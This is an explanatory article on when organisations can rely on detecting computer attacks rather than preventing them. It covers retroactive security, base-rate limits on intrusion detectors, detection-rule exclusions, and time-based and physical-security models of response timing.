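# Detecting attacks: when it is enough to defend or deter, and when attacks must be prevented

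## What it means to rely on detecting attacks

Computer security is the protection of information, and the machines that store and process it, from people who want to read it, change it or block access to it without permission. A defender can try to make an attack impossible, or can leave it possible and rely on detecting it, expecting that someone will then stop the attacker, repair the damage, or find and punish the culprit. Nearly every organisation does both. Specialists have long disagreed about how far defenders can rely on detection, and the answer may well differ for different kinds of harm.

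### Prevention, detection and deterrence

Prevention means any measure that makes an attack impossible or impractical, whether or not anyone would notice the attack. Detection means noticing that an attack is under way or has happened. Response is what the defender does after an alarm to stop or limit the attack, and recovery is restoring things to how they would have been without it. The *Cybersecurity Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024), a catalogue of security goals for organisations of any size, makes nearly the same distinctions under the headings Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. However, "Protect" includes measures that reduce an attack's impact as well as those that reduce its likelihood, so a backup copy counts as protection even though it doesn't keep intruders out.

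Deterrence acts on the attacker's decision to attack. Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, defines it as dissuading someone from an act by making them believe that its costs will exceed its expected benefit. The two classical forms are deterrence by denial, which makes success look too unlikely to be worth the effort, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with being caught and penalised. A vault door can serve as prevention if a burglar tries to drill through it, and as deterrence by denial if the burglar sees it and goes home. Nye stresses that denial has the practical advantage of working without attribution (establishing who the attacker is), which punishment requires.

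Some writers add "deterrence by detection", the idea that people behave if they expect to be exposed. Siebens, Pytlak and Scoggin (2025), in *Beyond Denial*, a policy report on deterring hostile acts online, describe it as arguably both a part of deterrence by punishment and a precondition for it. Exposure can do some damage to an attacker's reputation, and fear of unknown consequences may also deter, but they expect detection to deter rather weakly without a credible penalty behind it.

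### An intruder on a company's server

Suppose an intruder has broken into a company's server, which stores customers' names, addresses and card numbers and runs the program that pays suppliers. The staff cannot work without the server's disks. The intruder may copy the customer data, redirect a payment to another account, or encrypt the disks and demand a ransom for the key.

Each of these acts violates a different one of the three properties that information security has to provide under American federal law, as listed in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*. Copying the customer file violates confidentiality, which means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. Altering the payment violates integrity, which means guarding against improper modification or destruction. Encrypting the disks violates availability, which means timely and reliable access. Under the same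 statute, an act without lawful authority is already an "incident" if it puts one of these properties in imminent jeopardy, so an intruder who has logged in counts even before touching anything.

The three harms also differ in how easily the company would notice them without looking for them. Staff will discover encrypted disks when they try to start work. The company will learn of the altered payment when the supplier asks where its money is. But copying the customer file leaves the file unchanged and every program running, so the company may learn of the theft only when its customers' details turn up for sale, if it learns of it at all.

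In *Computer Security in the Real World*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson classifies the theft of money under integrity and the theft of information under secrecy, his word for confidentiality. This is presumably because money in a bank is an entry in a ledger, which a thief has to change, while a thief of information only has to read it. Someone else can perhaps change the ledger entry back.

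### The chain from trace to remedy

A defender who relies on detection needs several things to happen in order. The attack has to leave a trace, such as a log entry, a modified file or a burst of outgoing traffic. A person or a program has to notice the trace in time and recognize it as a sign of an attack. Finally, the defender has to be able to undo the damage, or someone has to identify the attacker and enforce a penalty.

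In the case of the altered payment, the server's log shows that somebody changed a supplier's account number at 2:40 a.m. The next day, a clerk compares the log with the supplier's invoices and notices the change. The bank then recalls the money, or the police visit the holder of the receiving account. Each step can fail. The intruder may have switched off the log. The clerk may never read it, or may read it a month later, when the money is gone. The receiving account may have been opened under a false name with a forged passport.

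Because every step has to succeed, the whole process can be much less reliable than any single step. If each of four steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work about 66% of the time (0.9^4). Assuming independence is optimistic, because a competent intruder will look for the weakest step and target it.

Whether an alarm comes in time depends on the remedy the defender has in mind. To interrupt the copying of the customer file, the company needs the alarm before the copying ends, but to restore the disks, it only needs the alarm while a clean backup still exists. To repair the payment records, the company must know what the intruder changed, but it needs to know who the intruder was only if it wants to punish them. Schneider (2009), in *Accountability for Perfection*, thought accountability could be an alternative to prevention, but that it requires attribution,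 which existing systems were poorly designed to support.

Neither remedy is available if nobody notices the attack. Lampson says in a footnote that an undetected attack is much more dangerous than an obvious one, because the attacker can repeat it and the victims do not know to change their compromised plans or call the police.

### Three senses of "undetectable"

People mean different things when they call an attack undetectable, and the remedy depends on which they mean. An early study, James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), already contains all the distinctions needed. The consultancy was advising a client on its audit trails, a computer's records of who used which files and programs, and when.

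An attack can be undetectable because it leaves no trace, though often this means only that it leaves none in the records the defender keeps. The study describes a "clandestine user" who has seized supervisory control of the machine and works below the level at which it makes audit records, or who temporarily alters the operating system so that it stops making them. An analyst with only those records would have no trace of the attack to find. The study's countermeasures all look for a trace elsewhere. The client could keep comparing the operating system's code with a reference copy, or measure from outside how busy the processor and memory are, though the study rates the chances of the latter as very weak. It could also give each major component its own independent record. On a network, an intruder would then have to subvert every machine between the point of entry and the target to suppress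 every record.

An attack can also leave a trace that nobody can distinguish from normal activity. Suppose the person copying customer records is an employee whose job includes opening them. The log shows the access, but the entry looks like ordinary work. James P. Anderson Co. thought that someone who extracted very large numbers of records should be detectable, but that no statistically satisfactory method would catch an authorised user who took two records too many. An outsider with a stolen password is easier to find, because the outsider's sessions are added to the real user's and may occur at unusual hours or involve unusual files. Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* bases a general design for detectors on the hypothesis that security violations appear as abnormal patterns of use in the audit records. The hypothesis fails when an attack produces the same pattern as ordinary work,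 and a longer log of the same kind will not help.

Other attacks go undetected because nobody looks for them. The client in the 1980 study gathered its audit data weekly or monthly and sent most of it to its own data-processing staff. Few systems of the time recorded failed login attempts, since with many users the records would have taken up too much of the machine's capacity. The consultancy concluded that audit trails were rarely complete and almost never suited to the needs of security officers. Lampson describes a lasting incentive for this neglect. Employees with too little access cannot work and complain at once, but nobody notices that they have too much until there is an audit or an obvious attack. Attacks missed for this reason are the easiest to make detectable, since the evidence already exists or would exist if someone spent the resources to collect it.

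### Lampson's case for retroactive security

Lampson (2013), in *Retroactive Security*, proposes that defenders concentrate on dealing with breaches afterwards instead of preventing them. He spent years designing the kind of protection he came to criticise, and he judges access control, the rules about who may do what on a computer, to have been a failure. Lampson (2015), in *Perspectives on Security*, explains that access control fails because its job is to refuse access, which stops people from doing their work. They then loosen the rules, usually too far, and no one notices until there is a disaster.

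He argues that security outside computing works on different principles. Burglars stay away from a house because they fear jail, not because the lock would delay them for long. The chance of being caught may be small, as long as it is large enough to make burglary a poor way to earn a living. The financial system is secure mainly because almost any transaction can be undone.

This rests on simple accounting from Lampson's earlier paper. The offender weighs the value of the loot against the risk of punishment, which is the size of the penalty times the probability of suffering it. The owner compares the price of protection with the expected loss, found by multiplying the chance of a loss by what it would cost to put right. If a theft that costs $20,000 to put right happens on average once in fifty years, the expected loss is $400 a year, so a lock that costs $1,000 a year in money and nuisance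 is a bad buy. On this view, perfect locks are almost never worth their price, though locks are still useful for discouraging casual intruders.

The practical programme is to track down and punish offenders, selectively undo the corruption that malicious software causes, and require online services to respect people's ownership of their personal data. Access control remains in a coarser form. Authentication (establishing who is making a request) and auditing become the most important features, because punishing offenders and undoing damage both require a record of who did what.

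The 2015 slides list intrusion detection among the things that have failed, though they measure success by wide adoption. Auditing in Lampson's sense does not have to raise an alarm, only to let someone reconstruct afterwards what happened. A scheme that acts after an attack can therefore work without intrusion detection when the victim notices the harm unaided, as with the missing payment or the encrypted disks. This argument is much less convincing for the copied customer file.

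A larger difficulty, Lampson concedes, is that attacks over the internet are hard to deter because the offenders are hard to find. He proposes accepting risky input only from accountable parties, meaning those whom someone can fine, expel from a community or send to jail, and browsing anonymously on a separate machine that holds nothing of value. This again restricts what is let in, but less strictly than conventional access control, since the purpose is to ensure that a culprit can be found and punished.

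### Harms that nobody can take back

The standing objection to relying on detection is that some losses cannot be put right afterwards. Lampson gives this reasoning himself when he explains why computer security came to aim for perfection. National security dominated the early work, and in that field the stakes are higher and there are no police or courts to punish the attacker, so avoiding mistakes matters more. One of his examples is an intruder who causes a missile to be fired. Investigators could use an excellent audit log to identify the intruder, but they could not undo the firing.

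Lampson met this objection when he presented the idea at a computer security conference in 2012. According to bristolcrypto's *Retroactive Security* (2012), a blog post about the talk, the audience listened with some astonishment, and several people asked about particular critical scenarios. Lampson replied that retroactive security would not be perfect but would improve on the existing situation. That may be true in the average case, but the questioners were asking about the worst case. His accounting measures a loss by the cost of recovering from it, which doesn't work for a fired missile because the damage can't be undone. Nye similarly distinguishes nuclear attack, which the United States has aimed to prevent entirely, from most hostile acts online, which resemble crime in that governments try to deter them and accept partial success.

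The customer file is a more ordinary example of the same problem. The company can replace its customers' card numbers after a theft, but the thief will still know their addresses. *Security in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, 2005) lists recovery through backups and restore points as a defensive strategy and notes that it helps with integrity, but does not say the same of secrecy.

None of this shows that prevention works, and its record is poor. *Doctrine for Cybersecurity* (Mulligan and Schneider, 2011) argues that neither prevention nor deterrence through accountability has proved effective, and proposes public health as a better model. Access rules also do little to stop an employee who is allowed to open the customer file from misusing it, which is why the 1980 study called audit trails virtually the only way to detect authorised but excessive use.

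People who agree that breaches will happen can still disagree about how strict access controls should be. An executive order by President Biden, reprinted in the U.S. Code, describes a "zero trust" security model for federal agencies. The model assumes that a breach is inevitable or has probably already occurred, which is close to Lampson's starting point, and it calls for constant monitoring for anomalous activity. It also prescribes granular access controls that allow each user only what the task requires. Lampson wants to make such controls coarser, because people who need to get their work done will loosen them.

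## How false alarms and missed attacks limit detectors

Detection works only if someone recognises the trace of an attack, but even a small network produces more log entries than anyone can read. Many organisations therefore run intrusion detectors, programs that check recorded events and raise an alarm when something looks suspicious. A detector can fail by missing an attack or by raising a false alarm over a harmless event. Because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks, false alarms often determine whether a detector is useful.

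### From event to alarm

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson distinguishes two ways of judging events such as logins, program starts and connections to other machines. One of these, signature detection, compares events with descriptions of known attacks written in advance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reproduces an example from Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. The rule raises an alarm whenever someone runs the Windows program certutil with the option that encodes a file, because a data thief may use it to smuggle files out. Other people encode files for legitimate reasons, and a note in the rule warns of false alarms.

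Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or machine. Suppose an employee of the company with the customer file usually opens about 40 customer records a day. If the same account opens 4,000 one night, an anomaly detector can raise an alarm even though nobody has described this attack before, whereas signature detectors have trouble with new attacks. But anomaly detectors also flag harmless new behaviour, and Axelsson warns that an attacker may be able to train one to treat the attack as normal.

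Many anomaly detectors give each event a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. If a company sets the threshold at 100 records a day, it will catch fairly small thefts, but it will also get an alarm whenever the billing department closes the month. A threshold of 3,000 avoids those alarms but misses a thief who takes 2,500. People who write signatures face the same choice when deciding how general to make a rule. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules for monitoring networks, found that rules matching a generalised characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increased analysts' workload, although specialists believe such rules cover more attacks.

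Engineers describe this trade-off with a curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that the detector flags. At one end the detector flags nothing, and at the other it flags everything. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along the curve. To catch more attacks at the same false alarm rate, the defender needs a better detector or better data.

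### Why most alarms can be false

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, pointed out that a detector can be right about nearly every event and still produce mostly false alarms. The reason is the low base rate, the share of all events that are in fact attacks. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* for the false alarm rate. Out of *N* events, *bN* are attacks, and these cause *dbN* alarms. The other (1 − *b*)*N* events are harmless and cause *f*(1 − *b*)*N* alarms. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives Bayes' rule:

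P(attack | alarm) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. An average intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so he grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. With two attempted intrusions a day, the base rate is 1 in 50,000. The share of alarms that are real then depends on the false alarm rate as follows:

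| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms, if the detector catches every attack | Real alarms, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% (two in three) | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% (one in 500) | 0.14% |

A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 correctly classifies 99% of harmless events and, in the third column, catches every attack. Yet someone who investigates its alarms will find 500 false ones for each real intrusion. If the detector caught only 70% of attacks, the share of alarms that are real would hardly change, but the company would miss about four intrusions a week.

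The same formula also gives the probability that there is no attack when the detector raises no alarm. This probability is close to 100% for any plausible detector, so Axelsson saw no cause for concern. But a high probability here doesn't show that a detector catches attacks, because at his base rate even one that never raised an alarm would be right 99.998% of the time.

The weakest part of Axelsson's argument is the base rate, which he admitted was a subjective estimate. The base rate also depends on what counts as an event. An intruder who works under a stolen identity for weeks will affect far more than ten log records, and attacks make up a larger share of events for a detector that judges a whole week of an account's activity at once. Axelsson acknowledged this, but thought his scenario still described many quick network attacks, where the defender cannot watch the intruder for long.

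### What analysts do with too many alarms

Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people will put up with, and turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also cites old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

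In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts at a working security operations centre, where an organisation's analysts watch for attacks. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran report that between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day and that 0.01% of them corresponded to true attacks, or roughly two to thirteen a day. Another 49% correctly matched a rule but came from activity with a business justification, so more accurate matching would not have removed them.

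Analysts usually respond by adding an exclusion to the noisy rule, so that it no longer flags, say, the company's backup program. Each exclusion may be sensible, but an attacker can use it to avoid detection. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to the Sigma collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long in rules that were the only ones in the collection that detected a particular attack technique. An attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that depend on a file's path just by choosing a filename.

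The study examined public rules, not the versions companies run, so it doesn't show how many such gaps exist in practice. Still, it suggests that defenders reduce false alarms partly by letting more attacks go undetected, and they get no alert when this happens.

Some recent detectors do much better. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) evaluates an AI agent whose alerts customers could grade. Customers graded 1,088 alerts from 208 organisations and marked 80.1% as right. The agent investigates security incidents, where attacks are presumably much more common than in raw logs, so this result is consistent with Axelsson's arithmetic.

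A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. In the table's row with 100 false alarms and two real ones a day, suppose a second detector examines only these 102 alarms, keeps both real ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the false ones. The analyst then sees about three alarms, two of them real. This assumes that whatever fooled the first detector doesn't also fool the second. Microsoft's reviewers traced many of the agent's remaining errors to administrative work that resembled an attack, and such work could easily fool both detectors. The 80.1% also leaves out any attacks that the agent missed.

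### Why laboratory accuracy overstates field performance

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning was harder to apply to intrusion detection than its success elsewhere suggested. Machine learning programs are good at recognising things similar to what they saw in training, but a detector of new attacks has to recognise something it has not seen. Ordinary network traffic also varies enormously, mistakes have serious consequences, and researchers have little realistic data for testing.

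Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026), in *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, measured how much the design of a test can distort its result. They collected 17,577 encrypted connections from 62 recordings of infections with Cobalt Strike, a tool attackers use to control hacked computers remotely. Encryption hides the content, so their classifiers used packet sizes, timing and details of the handshake that opens each connection. The best method reached an F1 score of 0.878 out of 1. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. But a program that called every connection malicious would have scored 0.711 on the same data.

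One mistake in preparing the data could have made the results look far better. The researchers replaced each handshake fingerprint with its frequency. When they deliberately calculated frequencies from the whole dataset, including the test data, F1 for the handshake features rose by 0.28. Some fingerprints occurred almost only in malicious traffic, so their frequencies partly revealed which traffic was malicious. Combining handshake and traffic features, which the study had set out to test, raised F1 by only 0.022.

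The base rate in the test was also misleading. In the recordings, 55.1% of connections were malicious, but many of them ran between the same pairs of machines. Counting each pair once per recording lowers the share to 4.2%. The share in a real network would be much lower still, so Nguyen-Huu and colleagues checked what would happen if the defender tolerated a false alarm rate of 1%. One combined classifier then found 13.2% of the malicious connections, and the method with the best F1 score found none. By Axelsson's standard, even a 1% rate is a thousand times too high. The test may also have been too easy or too hard, because the harmless traffic came from the same recordings of infected machines rather than from an ordinary office.

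Newer kinds of detector have similar trouble when the data change. *HIDBench* (2026) tested large language models as intrusion detectors. When the researchers switched to a harder collection with interleaved attacks, the average share of alarms that were real fell from 0.839 to 0.237 on one set of recordings and from 0.781 to 0.071 on another. In *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage*, Zilouchian, Chavez and Koch (2026) trained conventional classifiers on half of a standard dataset. Accuracy was nearly perfect on that half but about 70% on the other.

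### The attacker's choice between damage and stealth

An adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works and adjusts to it, can try to stay below the threshold, but this usually limits what the attacker can do. For example, if an alarm goes off at 3,000 customer records a night, a thief who wants to avoid it has to take fewer.

In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) measured the trade-off between strength and detectability for poisoning, an attack in which someone slips false examples into a machine-learning model's training data. The most damaging examples lay far from all the genuine ones, and simple outlier-detection programs found them easily. The researchers then limited how far the attacker could place a false example from its nearest genuine neighbour.

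Without a detector, a single false example among 50 genuine ones cut the model's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the defender discarded outliers, an attacker who stayed just within the limit was never caught but cut accuracy only to about 94%, so the detector prevented roughly three quarters of the loss in accuracy. An attacker who misjudged the limit and exceeded it had no effect, because the defender discarded the example.

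A stricter threshold limits what an attacker can do undetected, but Frederickson and colleagues note that it also rejects genuine data when conditions drift. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) derives a similar result for control systems whose sensor readings an attacker can falsify. As the defender lowers the threshold, the bound on the error that a hidden attack can cause shrinks in proportion, but below a certain level ordinary disturbances start to set off false alarms.

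Defenders have a reason to run a detector even if a skilled attacker will evade it, because evading it limits what the attacker can do in each step. But the total damage also depends on how long the intrusion lasts. A thief who copies 50 customer records every night will have more than 18,000 after a year. And some attacks do all their damage in one inconspicuous step, such as changing a single account number to redirect a supplier's payment.

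The trade-off also gets worse if the attacker can change what the detector measures without giving up much. Zilouchian and colleagues took the features that their classifier relied on most and moved the values for malicious traffic into the range typical of harmless traffic. The share of attacks caught fell from about 99% to 34% in the worst case. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues replaced both the handshake and the traffic features of malicious connections with values from harmless ones, and the F1 score fell to about 0.07. Both teams edited recorded data and did not run modified attacks, so a real attacker might not manage such complete disguises. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues estimate that an attacker can change the handshake in minutes by editing configuration files, but must give up speed, bandwidth and stability to disguise the timing and volume of traffic. Detectors should therefore rely, where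 possible, on features that attackers can't fake without such losses.

### Who discovers intrusions

Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigates break-ins for its clients, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that 52% of victims in its 2025 investigations had found evidence of the intrusion themselves. Another 34% learned of it from an outside body, such as the police or a security company, and 14% from the attacker, typically through a ransom note. The share who found the intrusion themselves rose from 6% in 2011 to 62% in 2017, fell to 37% in 2022 and stood at 43% in 2024.

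Victims learn of intrusions differently when the attacker wants them to know. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) reports that 44% of ransomware victims heard from the attacker, 41% found the intrusion themselves, and 15% heard from outsiders.

The 52% covers only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant then investigated, so it isn't the share of all intrusions that victims detect. It leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and break-ins that companies dealt with by themselves. It also includes cases in which an employee noticed something odd, so it doesn't measure how well detectors work. If, for illustration, half of all intrusions were never discovered and the discovered ones resembled Mandiant's cases, victims would be finding only 26% of intrusions themselves. The gap between the 52% and the true share is probably largest for quiet thefts of information.

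## When an alarm comes early enough to stop an attack

Even a detector that catches every attack and never raises a false alarm can't stop an attack if its alarms come too late. Whether an alarm comes early enough depends on how long the attacker needs to do the damage and how long the defender needs to respond. People who guard banks and nuclear sites have used these times in their calculations for decades, and some of their methods also apply to computers.

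### The time a barrier buys

Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security who proposed "time-based security" in 1999, states the condition for a successful defence as

P > D + R

where P is the time for which a barrier holds, D the time it takes to detect the attack and R the time it takes to react. Vaults work this way. Their strength is the time a torch of a given temperature needs to burn through the wall, and a vault that holds for half an hour is good enough if the guards always arrive within ten minutes.

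Schwartau's other example is a jewellery shop. Its window breaks at the first blow of a hammer, so P is zero. A sensor detects the breaking glass within a second. The alarm system then takes 20 seconds to call the police, who take 20 seconds to check the call and another 20 to send a car, which arrives one to four minutes later. Robbers who plan for the fastest response have 120 seconds.

If P is zero, the condition cannot hold, however good the alarm is. The shop is then exposed for E = D + R, which is 121 seconds here. The owner can still work out how much a robber could take in that time, and either insure against the loss or decide that it is bearable.

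Schwartau recommends setting P to zero for computer networks too, because nobody can measure how long a firewall or a password will hold. He imagines an intrusion detector that raises an alarm in 10 seconds. Notifying the person on duty takes two minutes, getting that person to a place where they can act takes five, and fixing the problem takes two. That gives the intruder 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau admits that these figures are optimistic. Notification alone can take up to 64 hours, from five on a Friday afternoon to nine on Monday morning.

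The loss also depends on how much damage the attacker can do per minute. If the server with the customer file sends 1,000 records a second, an intruder can copy 550,000 of them in 9 minutes and 10 seconds. If it limits each account to 500 records an hour, the intruder gets about 76 in that time. A company that waits two days before paying into a newly changed bank account also gives its clerk time to notice the change. Setting P to zero is sensible for a barrier of unknown strength, but too pessimistic for delays that the defender chooses.

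### The critical detection point

Schwartau's formula describes one barrier and an alarm that is certain to go off. An intruder at a nuclear site passes several barriers and sensors, and any of the sensors may fail to detect the intruder. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a training course on guarding such sites, deals with this through the principle of timely detection. A sensor helps stop the intruder only if, when it goes off, the intruder still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. The last sensor on the intruder's route that meets this requirement is the critical detection point.

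To find the last point at which an alarm can still stop an attack, analysts work backwards from the end of the attack. In an example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's course materials, *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, the guards need 100 seconds to arrive after an alarm. A thief's last tasks are to free the material from its tie-downs (60 seconds), leave through an emergency exit (10), cross the yard (30) and climb the fence (10). When the thief starts on the tie-downs, 110 seconds remain, so an alarm at that moment is just in time. An alarm on the emergency exit leaves only 50 seconds, so the guards arrive after the thief has escaped.

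The probability of interruption is the probability that at least one sensor up to the critical detection point catches the intruder. Yadav, Christian and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants*, calculate it by multiplying the probabilities that each sensor misses and subtracting the product from one. If the sensors catch an intruder with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₖ, then

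P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₖ)

Suppose a site has two sensors before the critical point, each of which detects half of all intruders, and a third after it that detects 90%. The probability that at least one of the three goes off is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 97.5%. But the third sensor detects intruders too late to stop them, so the probability of interruption is only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Judging the site by its detection rate alone would make it seem much safer than it is.

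Replacing the third sensor with a perfect one would raise detection to 100% but leave interruption at 75%. Improving one of the early sensors from 50% to 90% would raise interruption to 95%. The site could also delay intruders after the third sensor. If the delay were long enough to put that sensor before the critical point, interruption would rise to 97.5%.

An exercise from Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses this last method. Five attackers want to steal two containers of highly enriched uranium. They cross the fence on a ladder from the roof of a truck, which the fence's vibration sensors will probably miss, and blast through two doors. The raid takes 155 seconds, and the guards need 140 seconds to respond. The first alarm likely to go off is on the outer door, and only 100 seconds of the raid remain once the attackers are through it. The designers add another door just behind the outer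 one and fasten the containers with restraints that the attackers must cut. The raid now takes 240 seconds, with 160 remaining after the attackers pass the outer door and the new one, so the guards arrive in time. A higher fence might not have helped, because delay before the first alarm gives the guards no extra time.

Guards respond only after someone has judged an alarm to be real, so the designers also install cameras to help with that judgement. The course gives the judgement its own probability, separate from the probability of detection. Because false alarms also have to be judged, they use up response time even when they don't lead anyone to ignore a real one.

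The formula assumes that the sensors miss independently of each other. This can make a site look safer than it is, although Yadav and colleagues count it among the method's conservative simplifications. If a trick that fools the first sensor always fools the second, the two together catch 50% of intruders, not 75%. Intruders also choose their route, so Sandia National Laboratories rates a site by its weakest path. The guards must also overpower the intruders once they arrive. If they would do so 80% of the time, a 75% chance of interruption becomes a 60% chance of stopping the attack. The course's slides describe this simple multiplication as discredited and keep it only for teaching; practising analysts simulate the whole attack.

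The result also depends on which event counts as the end of the attack. A saboteur only has to reach the target, while a thief also has to get out. Yadav and colleagues argue that the usual method sets this endpoint too early for reactors, because wrecking the cooling pumps does not melt the core at once. They simulated attacks on an imaginary plant whose operators could connect portable pumps and generators after the sabotage. In one scenario, this option cut the probability of core damage from 33% to 4%.

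### How fast intruders move and how long they stay hidden

*Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, by MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, applies timely detection to sites that an attacker can enter through a door, a computer or both. Its simulated attacker moves stealthily until detected and then as fast as possible. This matters when estimating P, because an intruder who notices the alarm may finish much sooner than planned. But the researchers had to make up the delay and detection values for their safeguards. Engineers have tested fences and locks for decades, but comparable figures for computer defences were not widely available.

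Security companies instead measure how fast real intruders move. CrowdStrike (2026), which monitors its customers' systems for attacks, reports that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to another machine, which it calls "breakout time". It says this was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds.

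Breakout is a rough equivalent of the critical detection point. A defender who isolates the first machine before the intruder leaves it has only one computer to clean, but may have to search the whole network if the intruder gets out first. Schwartau's administrator, who needs 9 minutes and 10 seconds, would be quick enough to stop the average intruder but not the fastest. To judge their chances, defenders would need to know what share of intruders break out in under nine minutes, which they can't work out from the average breakout time.

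Breakout time is the wrong measure for some thefts. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike observed, the intruder began copying data within four minutes of entry. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group, Snarky Spider, that tricks employees over the phone into giving it access to the account they use to sign in to the company's online services. The group has stolen data less than five minutes after taking over an account, without having to spread to other machines. If the company keeps its customer file in such a service, the group can steal it without setting off an alarm that detects movement to a second machine.

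Defenders are usually much slower than this. According to Mandiant, the median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to intruders who hide for long periods, often in network edge devices that lack the usual monitoring.

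Mandiant's median of 14 days is nearly 700 times as long as CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, but the two figures come from different sets of intrusions. CrowdStrike watches for intruders while they are active, whereas clients call Mandiant in to investigate a break-in. Mandiant's median also includes ransomware cases in which the victim learned of the intrusion from the ransom note. In those cases, a short time to discovery means only that the attacker finished quickly, not that the defence worked.

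It would be better to compare the time to discovery with the time to the first theft of data within the same incident. Farhang and Grossklags tried this in *When to Invest in Security?* (2017), using a public database of 5,856 reported breaches. Of the 1,795 that involved hacking or malicious software, 150 had an exact time to discovery, averaging 198 days. Only five had an exact time to the first theft. Four of these also had an exact time to discovery, and in all four the attackers took data before anyone discovered the intrusion. In one case the theft came after two days and the discovery after fifteen, and in another the theft came after two months and the discovery after a year. The sample is tiny, and it is biased because an intrusion stopped in the first hour is unlikely to end up in a database of disclosed breaches.

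### Automated attacks and automated responses

Automation has shortened the time defenders have to stop an attack. Often one criminal group breaks in and hands its access to another, which then, for example, installs ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. In 2022, an analyst who saw a minor malware alert typically had a working day before the second group arrived. Mandiant now advises treating such alerts as urgent, which is hard for analysts who already get too many false alarms.

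Automated attackers can also do more damage per minute. CrowdStrike describes criminals who hijacked a company's access to a large language model and sent it nearly 200,000 requests in the first two minutes. Schwartau allows two minutes just to notify the person on duty.

A program can respond within 27 seconds, but no human can. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's cybersecurity authority, the Australian Signals Directorate, describes software that follows a "playbook" written in advance. When the software detects a certain kind of event, it may isolate a machine, block network traffic or revoke a user's credentials. A company can match the speed of automated attackers to the extent that it automates its response in this way.

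The disadvantage is that the program acts before anyone has checked the alarm. CrowdStrike's analysts and software sort through 14 million leads a day and notify customers about 36,000 times a year, or roughly once for every 140,000 leads. A program that isolated a machine at every lead would stop customers' work. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack, cut off the user or system concerned and disrupt services. It considers automated response unsuitable for most organisations without an experienced security team. Staff who distrust the software may also leave it unused after the company has paid a lot for it.

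The value of an automatic response depends on how much its mistakes cost. Suppose there are 50 false alarms for every real one, as at Axelsson's imaginary site when the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000. If isolating a laptop costs its user an hour of work worth $60, the company pays $3,000 in lost work for each real intrusion it interrupts. That is cheap if the intruder would otherwise have encrypted every disk. But if the program shuts down a server that the whole staff needs, and each mistake causes an hour's outage costing $20,000, 50 mistakes cost $1 million. An attacker who learns what triggers the shutdown could also cause one on purpose.

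The company could therefore let the program isolate laptops but require a person to approve shutting down the server. It could also use a milder automatic response, such as holding outgoing payments until someone checks the alarm. A mistaken hold delays payments by a few hours, but the server keeps running.

### Which of the three times to improve

Even an immediate alarm is no use if nobody is ready to act on it. Farhang and Grossklags illustrate this with a hijacking on 17 February 2014, when the copilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome took control of the plane and flew it to Geneva. The copilot told ground control about the hijacking, so detection was easy. But the plane landed at 6:02 in the morning, about two hours before the Swiss Air Force started work. AIN's *Swiss Fighters Stay On Ground During Hijack* (2014) reports that Italy and France sent up military aircraft to escort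 the plane while the Swiss jets stayed on the ground.

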